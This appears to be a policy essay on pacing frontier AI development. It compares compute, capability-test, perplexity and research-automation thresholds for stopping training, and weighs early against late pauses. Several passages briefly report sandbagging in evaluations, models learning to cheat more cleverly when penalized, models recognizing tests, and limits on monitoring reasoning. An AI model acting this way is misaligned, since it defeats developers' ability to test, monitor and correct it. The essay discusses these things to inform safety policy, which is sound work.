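A model's abilities aren't fixed when pretraining ends, which makes it even harder to say that a given run produced a safe or a dangerous model. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives the figures:

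| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o in ability, though the two are almost the same at predicting text. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than either of them but scores well below o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of o3's advantage came from reinforcement learning. The same pattern appears on a smaller scale in Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, which had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

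Pretraining leaves a model with many abilities that it uses unreliably or not at all, and developers can bring them out in several ways. The simplest is a better prompt. If the user asks the model to work through a problem step by step, it writes down intermediate results and can build on them, which greatly increases what it can do without lowering its loss. Reinforcement learning can then train the model to reason this way by default, by rewarding chains of reasoning that end in correct answers. Tools also help. A model that can run its own code can use the error messages to fix its mistakes, instead of having to get the code right the first time.

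Users can also simply let the model try again. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is about 63%. This matters most for tasks where a failed attempt has little consequence and success is obvious, as is often the case when breaking into a computer. A tester who fails five times out of five has learned very little about what a patient attacker could do.

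Epoch AI's research offers indirect evidence that the test setup matters. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the arrival of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. The fourth measure, which showed no speedup, used a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no external tools. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions. Epoch would have missed the speedup if it had used only that benchmark.

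The result of a dangerous-capability evaluation depends on both the model and the prompts, tools and patience of the people testing it. Someone else may find capabilities in the same model next year that the first testers missed. This is also why Karnofsky worried about model weights that seem harmless when they are stolen.

### Toby Ord's case that the returns are poor

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about existential risk, gives a reason to doubt that a very large run is bound to produce something alarming. He argued in a 2025 interview that halving a model's remaining error takes about a million times more compute, which he called "quite bad scaling". His figure matches a scaling law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. Halving the loss means increasing C by a factor of 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or just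 over a million.

Ord finds the returns to longer reasoning similarly unimpressive. OpenAI's celebrated chart showed its new o3 model solving about 80% of a set of visual puzzles and o1 solving about 20%, but o3 had used roughly a thousand times more compute. The chart's horizontal axis was logarithmic, and Ord read the results as consistent with o3 being no more efficient than o1. To solve one puzzle that Ord's ten-year-old could do in minutes, o3 made 1,024 separate attempts, wrote about as much text as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, and gave the answer that came up most often.

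The million-fold figure depends on what counts as error. The 2020 formula has no floor below which loss cannot fall, so it counts the unpredictable part of language as error that a model could still correct. With DeepMind's formula, halving the loss above the floor takes only about 90 times more compute. Nobody knows where the floor is for OpenAI's data, and Pachocki expects smaller reductions in loss to correspond to larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor.

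At recent growth rates, even a millionfold increase would take only about five and a half years. Jaime Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, said in AXRP's *37*, an interview from 2024, that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Better algorithms add a threefold yearly gain, which makes the combined growth twelvefold a year. As an example of the algorithmic gains, Sevilla cited GPT-2, which cost an estimated $100,000 to train in 2019. Five years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained an equivalent model for about $700.

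Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that newer models may not depend on ever-higher spending to run them. A commenter there proposed checking whether the cost of running models on METR's tasks is doubling faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. If it isn't, longer reasoning is not just producing the same ability at a higher cost.

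Ord still thinks this could be a transformative moment in history. GPT-3 used about 70 times more compute than GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times more than GPT-3. Under the 2020 formula, each step would cut the loss by only about a fifth, yet Ord says people felt the difference both times. His argument is a much better reason to think a $100 billion run might disappoint investors who expect a hundred times the intelligence of a $1 billion run than to think the model would be safe, because a modest fall in loss has been enough to change what people can do with a model.

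### How good have the predictions been?

People have predicted the inputs to AI rather well. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a story about the next few years, in which the largest model of 2024 took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. In 2024 AXRP's host noticed that Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini Ultra was the same. Sevilla warned that Epoch's estimate could be off by a factor of five, but Kokotajlo's forecast was still very good.

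Forecasters have a worse record on abilities and have erred in both directions. Extending a trend works only until the trend changes. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. Models without that kind of reasoning had been improving by 6 points a year. Extending that slower trend would have given a top score in the low 140s by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored about 162. Epoch fitted the faster trend to models released up to that month and projected a top score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1.

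Even if the steeper trend holds, that interval is wide for anyone planning safety work. A model at its upper edge would be 6 points above the central forecast, or about five months ahead at 14 points a year. A developer that had scheduled its safety work around the central forecast would then be about five months behind, even though the trend hadn't changed.

The change in pretraining loss was a bigger surprise. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times faster. Scaling laws alone would predict a slowdown. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the gap between the loss and its floor shrinks by the same fraction every year, so the yearly drops get smaller.

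OpenAI credits the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to work done by AI, although its newest models include meaningful design contributions from AI. The trend is uncertain because the data include only 13 models and the steep part of the line covers less than a year. Ord also worries that the graph's shape is an artifact of measurement. For instance, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it may not have corrected for that. This could distort the early slope, but it is a poor explanation for the recent one because the change came two years before the steep part begins.

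After investigating Anthropic from the inside, METR reported in November that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who follows the question closely, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

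Not everyone agrees that the forecasts have been too low. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks consist of tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that models do much worse on the messy work inside real companies. Kapoor and his colleagues see the same gap between checkable and open-ended work. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario suggested.

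Naam and METR can both be right, because they measure different things. Naam's evidence is reassuring if the worry is AI running a company or a coup, but less so if the worry is hacking. Hacking looks a lot like the tasks on which progress has outrun the forecasts, because a program either gets into the server or doesn't.

### What six months of delay costs

Suppose that a company notices a worrying ability, tests it and decides what to do, and that all this takes L months. If the ability doubles every D months, it has meanwhile grown by a factor of

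2^(L/D)

A capability that doubles every 4 months grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, in six months. METR originally estimated that models' time horizons double every 7 months. *METR Time Horizons*, an article on the group's update from early 2026, puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for more recent models. That raises the six-month growth factor from 1.8 to 3.3.

| Months to notice, test and decide | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3.5 months |
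|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 3.3 | 8.0 | 10.8 |

A six-month lag is realistic, since OpenAI took about that long to release GPT-4 after training it. If the pace of progress doubled again and carried over fully to task length, the doubling time D would fall to 1.75 months, and growth over six months would be about 11-fold. The formula describes the frontier as a whole, so a company that stops training while it decides what to do holds back its own contribution to that growth but not its rivals'.

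If pretraining loss fell at the old rate of 0.022 a year, a developer at 0.76 would need about three years to reach the range of 0.68 to 0.70 where Pachocki expects new abilities. At the recent rate, it would enter that range in under five months and leave it in about six. A company that took half a year to decide whether to stop before the range would have passed through it by the time it decided.

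A company could in principle solve this by acting early, but METR's test isn't precise enough to show when to start. If a time horizon of 100 hours would be dangerous, the response takes six months, and time horizons double every 3.5 months, the company should start responding at about 30 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's set, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its ability. METR estimates its time horizon at 12 hours, but the confidence interval runs from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee notes. A company using that estimate might have nine months left before it reached the 30-hour mark, or it might have passed it four months ago.

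## What could mark the dangerous point?

A company that wants to act early enough needs a measurable threshold, and people have proposed four kinds. Governments have used training compute. The AI companies' own safety policies mostly rely on tests of particular abilities, such as hacking. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested perplexity, and many researchers favor tracking how much AI research AI does by itself. An ideal measure would be closely tied to danger and available before the run starts, but none of the four meets both criteria. What a company knows in advance, such as how many chips it will use, is a weak indicator of danger, and the most direct evidence requires a model to test.

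### Training compute

The two best-known compute thresholds differ by a factor of ten. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and added another for data centers capable of 10^20 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*).

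A developer that crosses either line can keep training but takes on extra testing and reporting. Both lines are also far below the run discussed here. At the rental prices used earlier, a $6 billion run would use roughly 3 × 10^27 FLOP, while 10^25 FLOP costs about $19 million and 10^26 about $190 million. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European figure. Anyone who wants a stop at one giant run would have to set a new line, probably above 10^27 FLOP.

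Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, concedes that rules about abilities would be more direct. But developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained or even released it, and by then someone may have stolen it. Compute is a proxy that the developer knows beforehand, because it depends on how many chips the run will use and for how long. A compute threshold also exempts almost everyone, since only a few companies can attempt a frontier run, and each does so once or twice a year.

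In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose stopping training runs at a worldwide compute cap, with licenses for large clusters and tamper-proof limits in the chips. They prefer this to dangerous-capability evaluations because a cap applies whatever the danger is, while testers look only for dangers they have thought of. A model could pass every test for weapons and hacking and still be dangerous in a way nobody had imagined.

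This is a good argument for having a compute threshold, but it gives little guidance on where to put it. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention 10^25 FLOP as a figure in regulatory proposals, but reaching that number doesn't in itself indicate danger, and developers have gone well past it.

#### A line that has to fall

Belfield writes that governments expected to raise the 10^26 threshold over time so that it would continue to affect only a small number of frontier systems. People who fear catastrophe want to lower it. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, written for a 2023 online debate on pausing AI, argues that algorithmic progress can turn a very likely safe amount of compute into a plausibly unsafe one. The two sides disagree because the threshold is used both to pick out the largest runs, which requires raising it as the industry scales up, and to mark a fixed level of danger, which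 requires lowering it as algorithms improve.

It would have to fall fast. If better algorithms triple the value of the same compute each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then a line that was safe at the start has to drop to

safe compute after t years = safe compute at the start ÷ 3^t

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years, less than OpenAI used for GPT-4. After five years it would be about 4 × 10^23, and a run of that size costs less than a million dollars at the same rental prices. A regulator that began by watching five companies would end up watching universities and small startups. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* accepts the first part of this argument and leaves open a future ban on systems of GPT-4's size.

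Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel should revise the line regularly. They point out that the European Commission can already change its threshold without a full vote of Parliament. The panel would choose the new figure by giving models a broad set of ability tests. If a new model matched the old record with a third of the compute, the panel would cut the line to about a third of its previous level, and keep a large safety margin because the tests are imprecise. So even advocates of compute thresholds need evaluations, though they use them to measure general progress and don't expect them to find every danger.

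#### Progress outside pretraining

In early 2025, Caputo, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, worried that laws built around pretraining would become less effective just as new risks appeared. The leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their latest big pretraining runs and were getting better results by training models to reason at length. If pretraining reached a ceiling, which he called the pretraining frontier, many more companies could catch up with the leaders, and regulators would no longer have a short list of firms to watch.

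He was right about the year that followed. OpenAI's data show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and thezvi concludes that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. This supports compute thresholds less than one might expect, because much of the recent gain may come from using compute better. For this reason, a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute.

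Lawmakers can fix part of the problem by counting all training compute. The European law already refers to "cumulative" training compute, which could be read broadly to include reinforcement learning. Including the compute a finished model uses to produce answers would be a stretch, and no count of training operations covers a better prompt or a new tool. Caputo proposes making companies disclose more, tracking other scarce inputs such as data, and giving regulators more staff. These proposals are all sensible, but none sets a numerical threshold at which a company should stop.

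### Tested abilities

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests its models for abilities that could lead to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The tests cover three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds. A model at the High threshold would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI needs strong safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold would create a new kind of danger, and the safeguards have to be in place during development.

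At a Critical threshold, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard. This is close to what advocates of a pause want, except that the trigger is a dangerous ability, whatever the size of the run.

In cybersecurity, a model can reach Critical in two ways. The first is to produce, with no human help, "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is a working method of breaking in through a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. The owners of "hardened" systems have taken serious steps to protect them, and "critical" systems might include a power grid or a bank's payment network. The second way is to invent and carry out a new attack on such a target when the user has supplied only a general goal.

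The wording specifies the kind of skill but not how many systems count as "many". If a model breaks into four hardened systems and fails at sixteen, one reader could say it has crossed the line and another that it hasn't. Much also depends on whether a company has to show that its model is dangerous or that it is safe. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its model Astra had reached Critical, more than three weeks before OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed it. When the tests are this uncertain, a company that acts as soon as it can't rule out danger will stop earlier than one that waits for confirmation, even if both have the same threshold.

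#### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists thresholds for weapons, automated research and sabotage by AI. The lower weapons threshold concerns models that can significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. The higher one concerns new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, who might number only in the hundreds.

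The sabotage threshold depends on how people use the model as well as on what it can do. It applies to systems that an organization relies on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely. A model might be below the threshold in a locked test environment and above it once Anthropic lets it help train its successor, and no measurement of the training run could detect that change.

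Anthropic's thresholds used to come with a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. Anthropic also declines to give much detail in advance about which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, because it thinks the field is moving too fast.

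Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, is broadly similar. It sets "Critical Capability Levels" in areas including biological weapons, hacking and AI research, and the company uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one.

#### How ability tests fail

Capability evaluations are of limited use to anyone who wants to stop before a run, because there is no model to test yet. Open Philanthropy warned that these evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected, partly because researchers still don't understand the way many abilities grow with scale.

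Models may also do worse in a test than in real use. OpenAI calls this sandbagging, and its policy is to either find a test that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. The second option is sound in principle, but with a cautious enough limit, every new model could count as dangerous.

The complaint about unknown dangers is harder to answer, because OpenAI tracks an area only if someone can identify a plausible route to severe harm and a way to measure the relevant ability. Those conditions are reasonable for a testing program, but they exclude by design any danger that nobody has thought of. The company also keeps a list of less understood risks to study, including models that copy themselves or undermine their own safeguards. A separate document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss of control.

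The company that might have to stop also writes the threshold, runs the tests and can change the rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. OpenAI may be acting in good faith, since it wrote the thresholds for models that didn't exist yet and has learned a lot since. But a company is most tempted to reinterpret a threshold when it is about to cross it.

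Even so, the strongest case is for using tested abilities to mark actual danger. A model that can break into a power grid on its own is dangerous regardless of how many operations went into training it.

### Perplexity

In OpenAI's proposal of November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Jakub Pachocki look for a measure that tracks ability and that developers can read earlier. They want the industry to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to let developers past each one only after they have shown that their safeguards are sufficient. They would use perplexity, which they call "our closest approximation of model IQ", alongside other evaluations. They would also limit how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, even if researchers had aligned it perfectly, because they think people may be unable to control something far beyond their understanding.

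Pachocki chooses a pretraining measure because he thinks pretraining creates a model's surprising abilities and everything afterwards brings them out. He calls the result of pretraining "an alien mind", a phrase he had already used as a title. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) describes a night in 2023 when he realized that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. If he is right about pretraining, limiting what happens afterwards does not address the source of those abilities.

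Perplexity has a big practical advantage over ability tests because a developer can forecast it before the run and measure it throughout. If the industry agreed on a limit of, say, 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, a developer could plan to stop there, which nobody can do with a threshold like "many hardened systems". The developer could also halt the run partway if the loss fell faster than expected.

#### Why the first limit concerns monitoring

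OpenAI's leaders want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) uses to mean how reliably a monitor can catch errors or unsafe conduct by reading a model's reasoning and watching its actions. For example, if a model writes down a plan to cheat on a coding task, a second model reading its reasoning can flag the plan. Without such a written plan, the monitor can check only the finished code.

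Models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, and Pachocki expects the trend to continue. He also expects them to become better at recognizing when someone is testing them. He suggests a concrete advance in understanding or monitoring AI as a condition for passing the first limit, such as a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning.

That condition is better than a fixed number of months because it ties the stop to the problem that justifies it, but it is incomplete. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that the proposal doesn't set a first limit or a date. Someone would also have to decide what counts as a successor, and whether a new monitor that caught 95% of planted cheating on today's models would be good enough for a model nobody had trained yet.

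#### Comparing one company with another

A shared limit requires scores that mean the same thing everywhere, and at present they don't. One reason is the way each company splits text into tokens. Loss is an average per token, so a company that uses longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions on the same text. Suppose that two models predict a file equally well overall, but one splits it into tokens of 4 bytes on average and the other into tokens of 5 bytes. If the first model scores 0.76, the second scores

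0.76 × 5/4 = 0.95

On OpenAI's scale, a model began solving open problems in mathematics at 0.76, and 0.95 is about halfway between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The two models in the example are equally good.

This part of the problem has a known solution. Researchers can convert the score into bits per byte:

bits per byte = loss ÷ (ln 2 × bytes per token)

Both models then score about 0.27. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has recommended this measure for comparisons between companies. He supports OpenAI's initiative and published a score of 0.819 for Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, close to the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two scores are directly comparable only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test set.

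The choice of test text is another problem. OpenAI measures its models on its own internal code, which it can hardly give to every competitor. Pachocki warns that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. A new model from a company that uses less code in pretraining could likewise look weaker than it is. A binding limit would encourage this, since a developer could leave certain data out of pretraining, pass the check, and add the data afterwards.

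#### What perplexity misses

OpenAI also admits that its measure doesn't capture gains from reasoning, which is a serious gap. A limit of 0.85 would have allowed every model the company made up to GPT-5.2, including o1 and o3. A developer that reached the limit could move its spending from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The rule would then slow the growth of pretraining while the model continued to improve.

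*There is no IQ for AI* argues against the widespread and mostly unexamined belief that AI will reach predictable thresholds of intelligence, and blames this belief for many disagreements about safety. OpenAI's comparison with IQ is open to this objection. Pachocki in effect answers that the score has tracked very large changes in ability for years. That supports using perplexity as a warning that new abilities may be coming, but it gives little reason to think that a model at 0.71 is safe and one at 0.69 isn't.

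Google DeepMind researchers have pointed out that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. METR's Ajeya Cotra is more favorable and calls perplexity a natural metric for limits in many possible pacing schemes. Anthropic has said it prefers capability evaluations and hasn't published comparable figures. thezvi wants it to publish them, but notes that securities law may be an obstacle because the company's quiet period after its stock market listing lasts until December 14. In the meantime, a single company's scores can still show whether its own models are improving faster than before, since that comparison doesn't require a test shared with other companies.

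### The share of AI research that AI does

The last marker is how much of the work of improving AI is done by AI. Unlike compute, test results and perplexity, it describes the company that built the model rather than the model itself. If AI does enough of that work, progress may speed up so much that people can't check each new model before the next one arrives.

A simple formula, borrowed from computer engineering, shows why full automation has a special place in this argument. Suppose that AI takes over a share s of the research work and does it instantly, while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then runs faster by a factor of

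1 ÷ (1 − s)

If AI did its share of the work instantly, automating 50% of research would make it twice as fast, 90% ten times as fast, and 99% a hundred times as fast. The last few percent matter more than all the earlier ones because people are the bottleneck until they are out of the process altogether. Real research is slower than this because AI takes time to do its share and experiments need chips. But unlike the smooth curves in the previous section, this one has a distinct point of change at 100% automation.

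#### Where the companies draw the line

OpenAI treats fully automated AI research as Critical and gives two signs of it. One is an AI agent that is better at research than any human scientist. The other is a jump between generations, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, or about four weeks. OpenAI would have to sustain that pace for several months.

Anthropic sets a lower line, which it would consider crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also count a "dramatic acceleration", meaning that AI progress had doubled in speed and that automation was plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one. If better chips and algorithms normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, they would have to multiply it by 9 × 9,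 or 81.

In March 2025, Anthropic split this threshold into two levels, one for automating the work of entry-level researchers and one for dramatic acceleration, according to its record of changes. The July 2026 version has no separate entry-level threshold, though it says earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra read the findings alongside Anthropic's policy, which sets the "dramatic acceleration" line at a doubling, and concluded that the company had already crossed it, thezvi reports. That conclusion is uncertain because METR's range extends below two. The whole range is well below OpenAI's fivefold standard, so the same laboratory could already be past the dangerous point under Anthropic's policy but well short of it under OpenAI's.

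#### Measuring it

The companies published several measurements of different things in 2026. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which OpenAI published in November, reported that the company's agents completed about 46% of the research tasks they received in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents completed these tasks without human help.

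Neither number converts easily into a research speedup. By the formula above, a 26% share would make research only about 1.35 times as fast, less than METR's central estimate, probably because AI also speeds up the work that people still lead, which the formula ignores. OpenAI's average covers success rates ranging from 79% at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. If a project needs both, the people doing the second kind of work delay the rest.

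Naam's evidence that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities comes from inside OpenAI and Google. He uses little from Anthropic, which he says hasn't released equally detailed data, while METR's estimate of a doubling is about Anthropic alone. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect differences between the companies. METR also reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it. Outsiders can't rely on public models either, because, as thezvi notes, someone who looks only at those can argue that the pace has barely changed, while the acceleration becomes clear once unreleased models are included.

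#### Is full automation the right line?

OpenAI has said that fully autonomous self-improvement isn't happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, the company fears that AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, and that people could lose practical control over its development. An earlier proposal, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety in 2024, made human approval and assistance the test. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) objects that nobody has made clear what meaningful approval would involve. A manager could approve fifty experiments a day without understanding any of them. The paper came out of a two-day workshop at which 20 experts from industry, universities, government and civil society broadly agreed on two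 thresholds for autonomous AI research, so there is some support for acting while humans are still involved in the process.

Pachocki gives a stronger reason to act earlier. He agrees that companies should avoid full automation, but thinks the usual focus on it misses the crucial possibility that AI could transform the search for better pretraining algorithms while people still do most of the other work. He thinks this could conceivably happen as soon as 2027, much as AI suddenly began solving open mathematical problems. A company that tracked only its overall share of automated work could see 40% or 50%, conclude that full automation was far off, and miss the change. He sees it as an advantage of perplexity that it would reflect the resulting progress regardless of how much of the research AI had done.

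Research automation also differs from the other markers because it doesn't describe a particular training run. A company can know before it starts training that its existing models have doubled the speed of its research. That is a good reason to expect the next model to arrive sooner and be harder to check, but the company can't tell from it what that model will be able to do.

### Using them together

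No marker works well alone, and their supporters have mostly stopped claiming otherwise. A company that relied only on ability tests would discover the danger too late, and one that relied only on compute would stop some harmless runs and miss some dangerous ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use ability tests to adjust a compute threshold, and OpenAI would combine perplexity with other evaluations. When a company is deciding whether to stop before a very large run, planned compute and forecast loss are the natural triggers for a review, since it knows both beforehand. Tests on the best available models and the measured speed of research would then inform the decision.

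| Marker | What people measure | When they know | How it fails | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in training | Before the run | Better algorithms and later training add abilities below the line | EU lawmakers, the Biden administration, campaigners for a pause |
| Tested abilities | Whether a model can do specific dangerous things | During training at the earliest, often after it | Testers miss abilities, models underperform in tests, and companies can rewrite the thresholds | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in their safety policies |
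| Perplexity | How well a model predicts unseen text | Forecast before the run, measured during it | Scores differ between companies and omit gains from reasoning | OpenAI's leaders and Microsoft's AI chief |
| Automated AI research | The share of research AI does, or how much faster progress becomes | Between runs, with months needed to confirm a lasting change | Share and speed can diverge, and outsiders can't see the evidence | OpenAI and Anthropic, as one threshold among several |

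## Should the stop come early or as late as possible?

A company can use a marker to tell that danger is approaching, but it still has to decide how early to stop. Stopping early leaves a wide margin for error, though the company may spend the pause studying models too weak for it to learn much from. It can study stronger models if it waits, but then a small mistake in its estimates means that it trains a dangerous model.

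Researchers, forecasters and campaigners debated this question in September 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can. They all thought AI was dangerous, but the organizers couldn't find anybody to defend a plain six-month pause, which that year's open letter had requested. Many participants had signed the letter as a compromise. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway, so the pause could have ended without delaying anything.

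### Early, surgical, conditional and stepwise stops

People who favor an early stop would hold off on the next frontier training run, even if it probably wouldn't produce a catastrophic model, because they expect stopping to get harder with time.

A surgical pause comes just before the dangerous model. It has to be short because whoever stops uses up their lead over rivals, and its supporters want to save that lead for when safety research is most productive. They admit that it may be unclear how close the danger is or how long the lead is, and recommend being very conservative about both.

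In a conditional stop, a stated event starts or ends the pause. David Manheim, a participant in the 2023 debate, proposed an agency modeled on the US drug regulator. It would quickly approve small models and minor new uses of existing models but examine frontier models closely. In one version of this idea, development stops until the agency exists.

A 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, argued that developers should ideally make models slightly bigger, stop to test and reflect, and then repeat the process. But in the post's view, the most important stop is the one before a model powerful enough to make humans obsolete, and it should last as long as the safety work takes.

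Small steps cost more than they might seem to. Suppose a developer wants to use ten times more compute than last time. It can make one jump, or take four steps of about 1.8 times each. By DeepMind's scaling law, the jump removes about 30% of the loss above the floor, and each small step removes about 8%. If the developer trains a new model from scratch at every step, the four runs use

1.8 + 3.2 + 5.6 + 10 = 20.6

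times the old amount of compute, roughly double the cost of the single jump. Four reviews of three months each also take a year. The developer could save much of the compute by continuing to train the same model, though it would then be guarding a partly trained model throughout. And a small step in compute can still bring a large change in ability, since small drops in loss have done so before.

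### The case for waiting

The best-known argument for waiting is that a pause would harm alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose argues that engineers almost never get a complex system right on the first try, so they have to watch what it does, correct it and watch again. A pause would interrupt this process because alignment researchers could test their ideas only on old models.

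Belrose thought the world had already seen how alignment research goes without capable models to study. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. She thought the results were poor and some were misleading. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which led the theoretical work, has admitted that its efforts failed.

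That comparison is weaker than it looks, because researchers before 2020 had no capable models, whereas researchers during a pause would keep every model that already existed. The failure of one theoretical program also doesn't show that the problem was easier than the theorists thought, since they may have made a reasonable attempt at something very hard.

Later evidence supports Belrose's point about research better than her optimism about alignment. She argued that training almost surely removes a model's secret bad intentions, because the algorithm that adjusts the network has access to everything inside it. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reports that by 2026, developers had found that models they penalized for cheating sometimes learned to cheat more cleverly. But researchers could discover this only because they had models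 capable of clever cheating, which supports her claim that stronger models make better research subjects.

### Amodei's change of mind

Dario Amodei accepts the argument for waiting in 2023 but thinks the wait is now over. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that came before the one announcing Anthropic's delay, Amodei (2026) says a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

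Planned Obsolescence took the opposite view when GPT-4 was new, calling that moment an obvious golden age for alignment work. Both views were partly right. Researchers still had plenty to learn from GPT-4, but it couldn't have organized a group of agents to break out of a test, so they couldn't have used it to study why agents do that.

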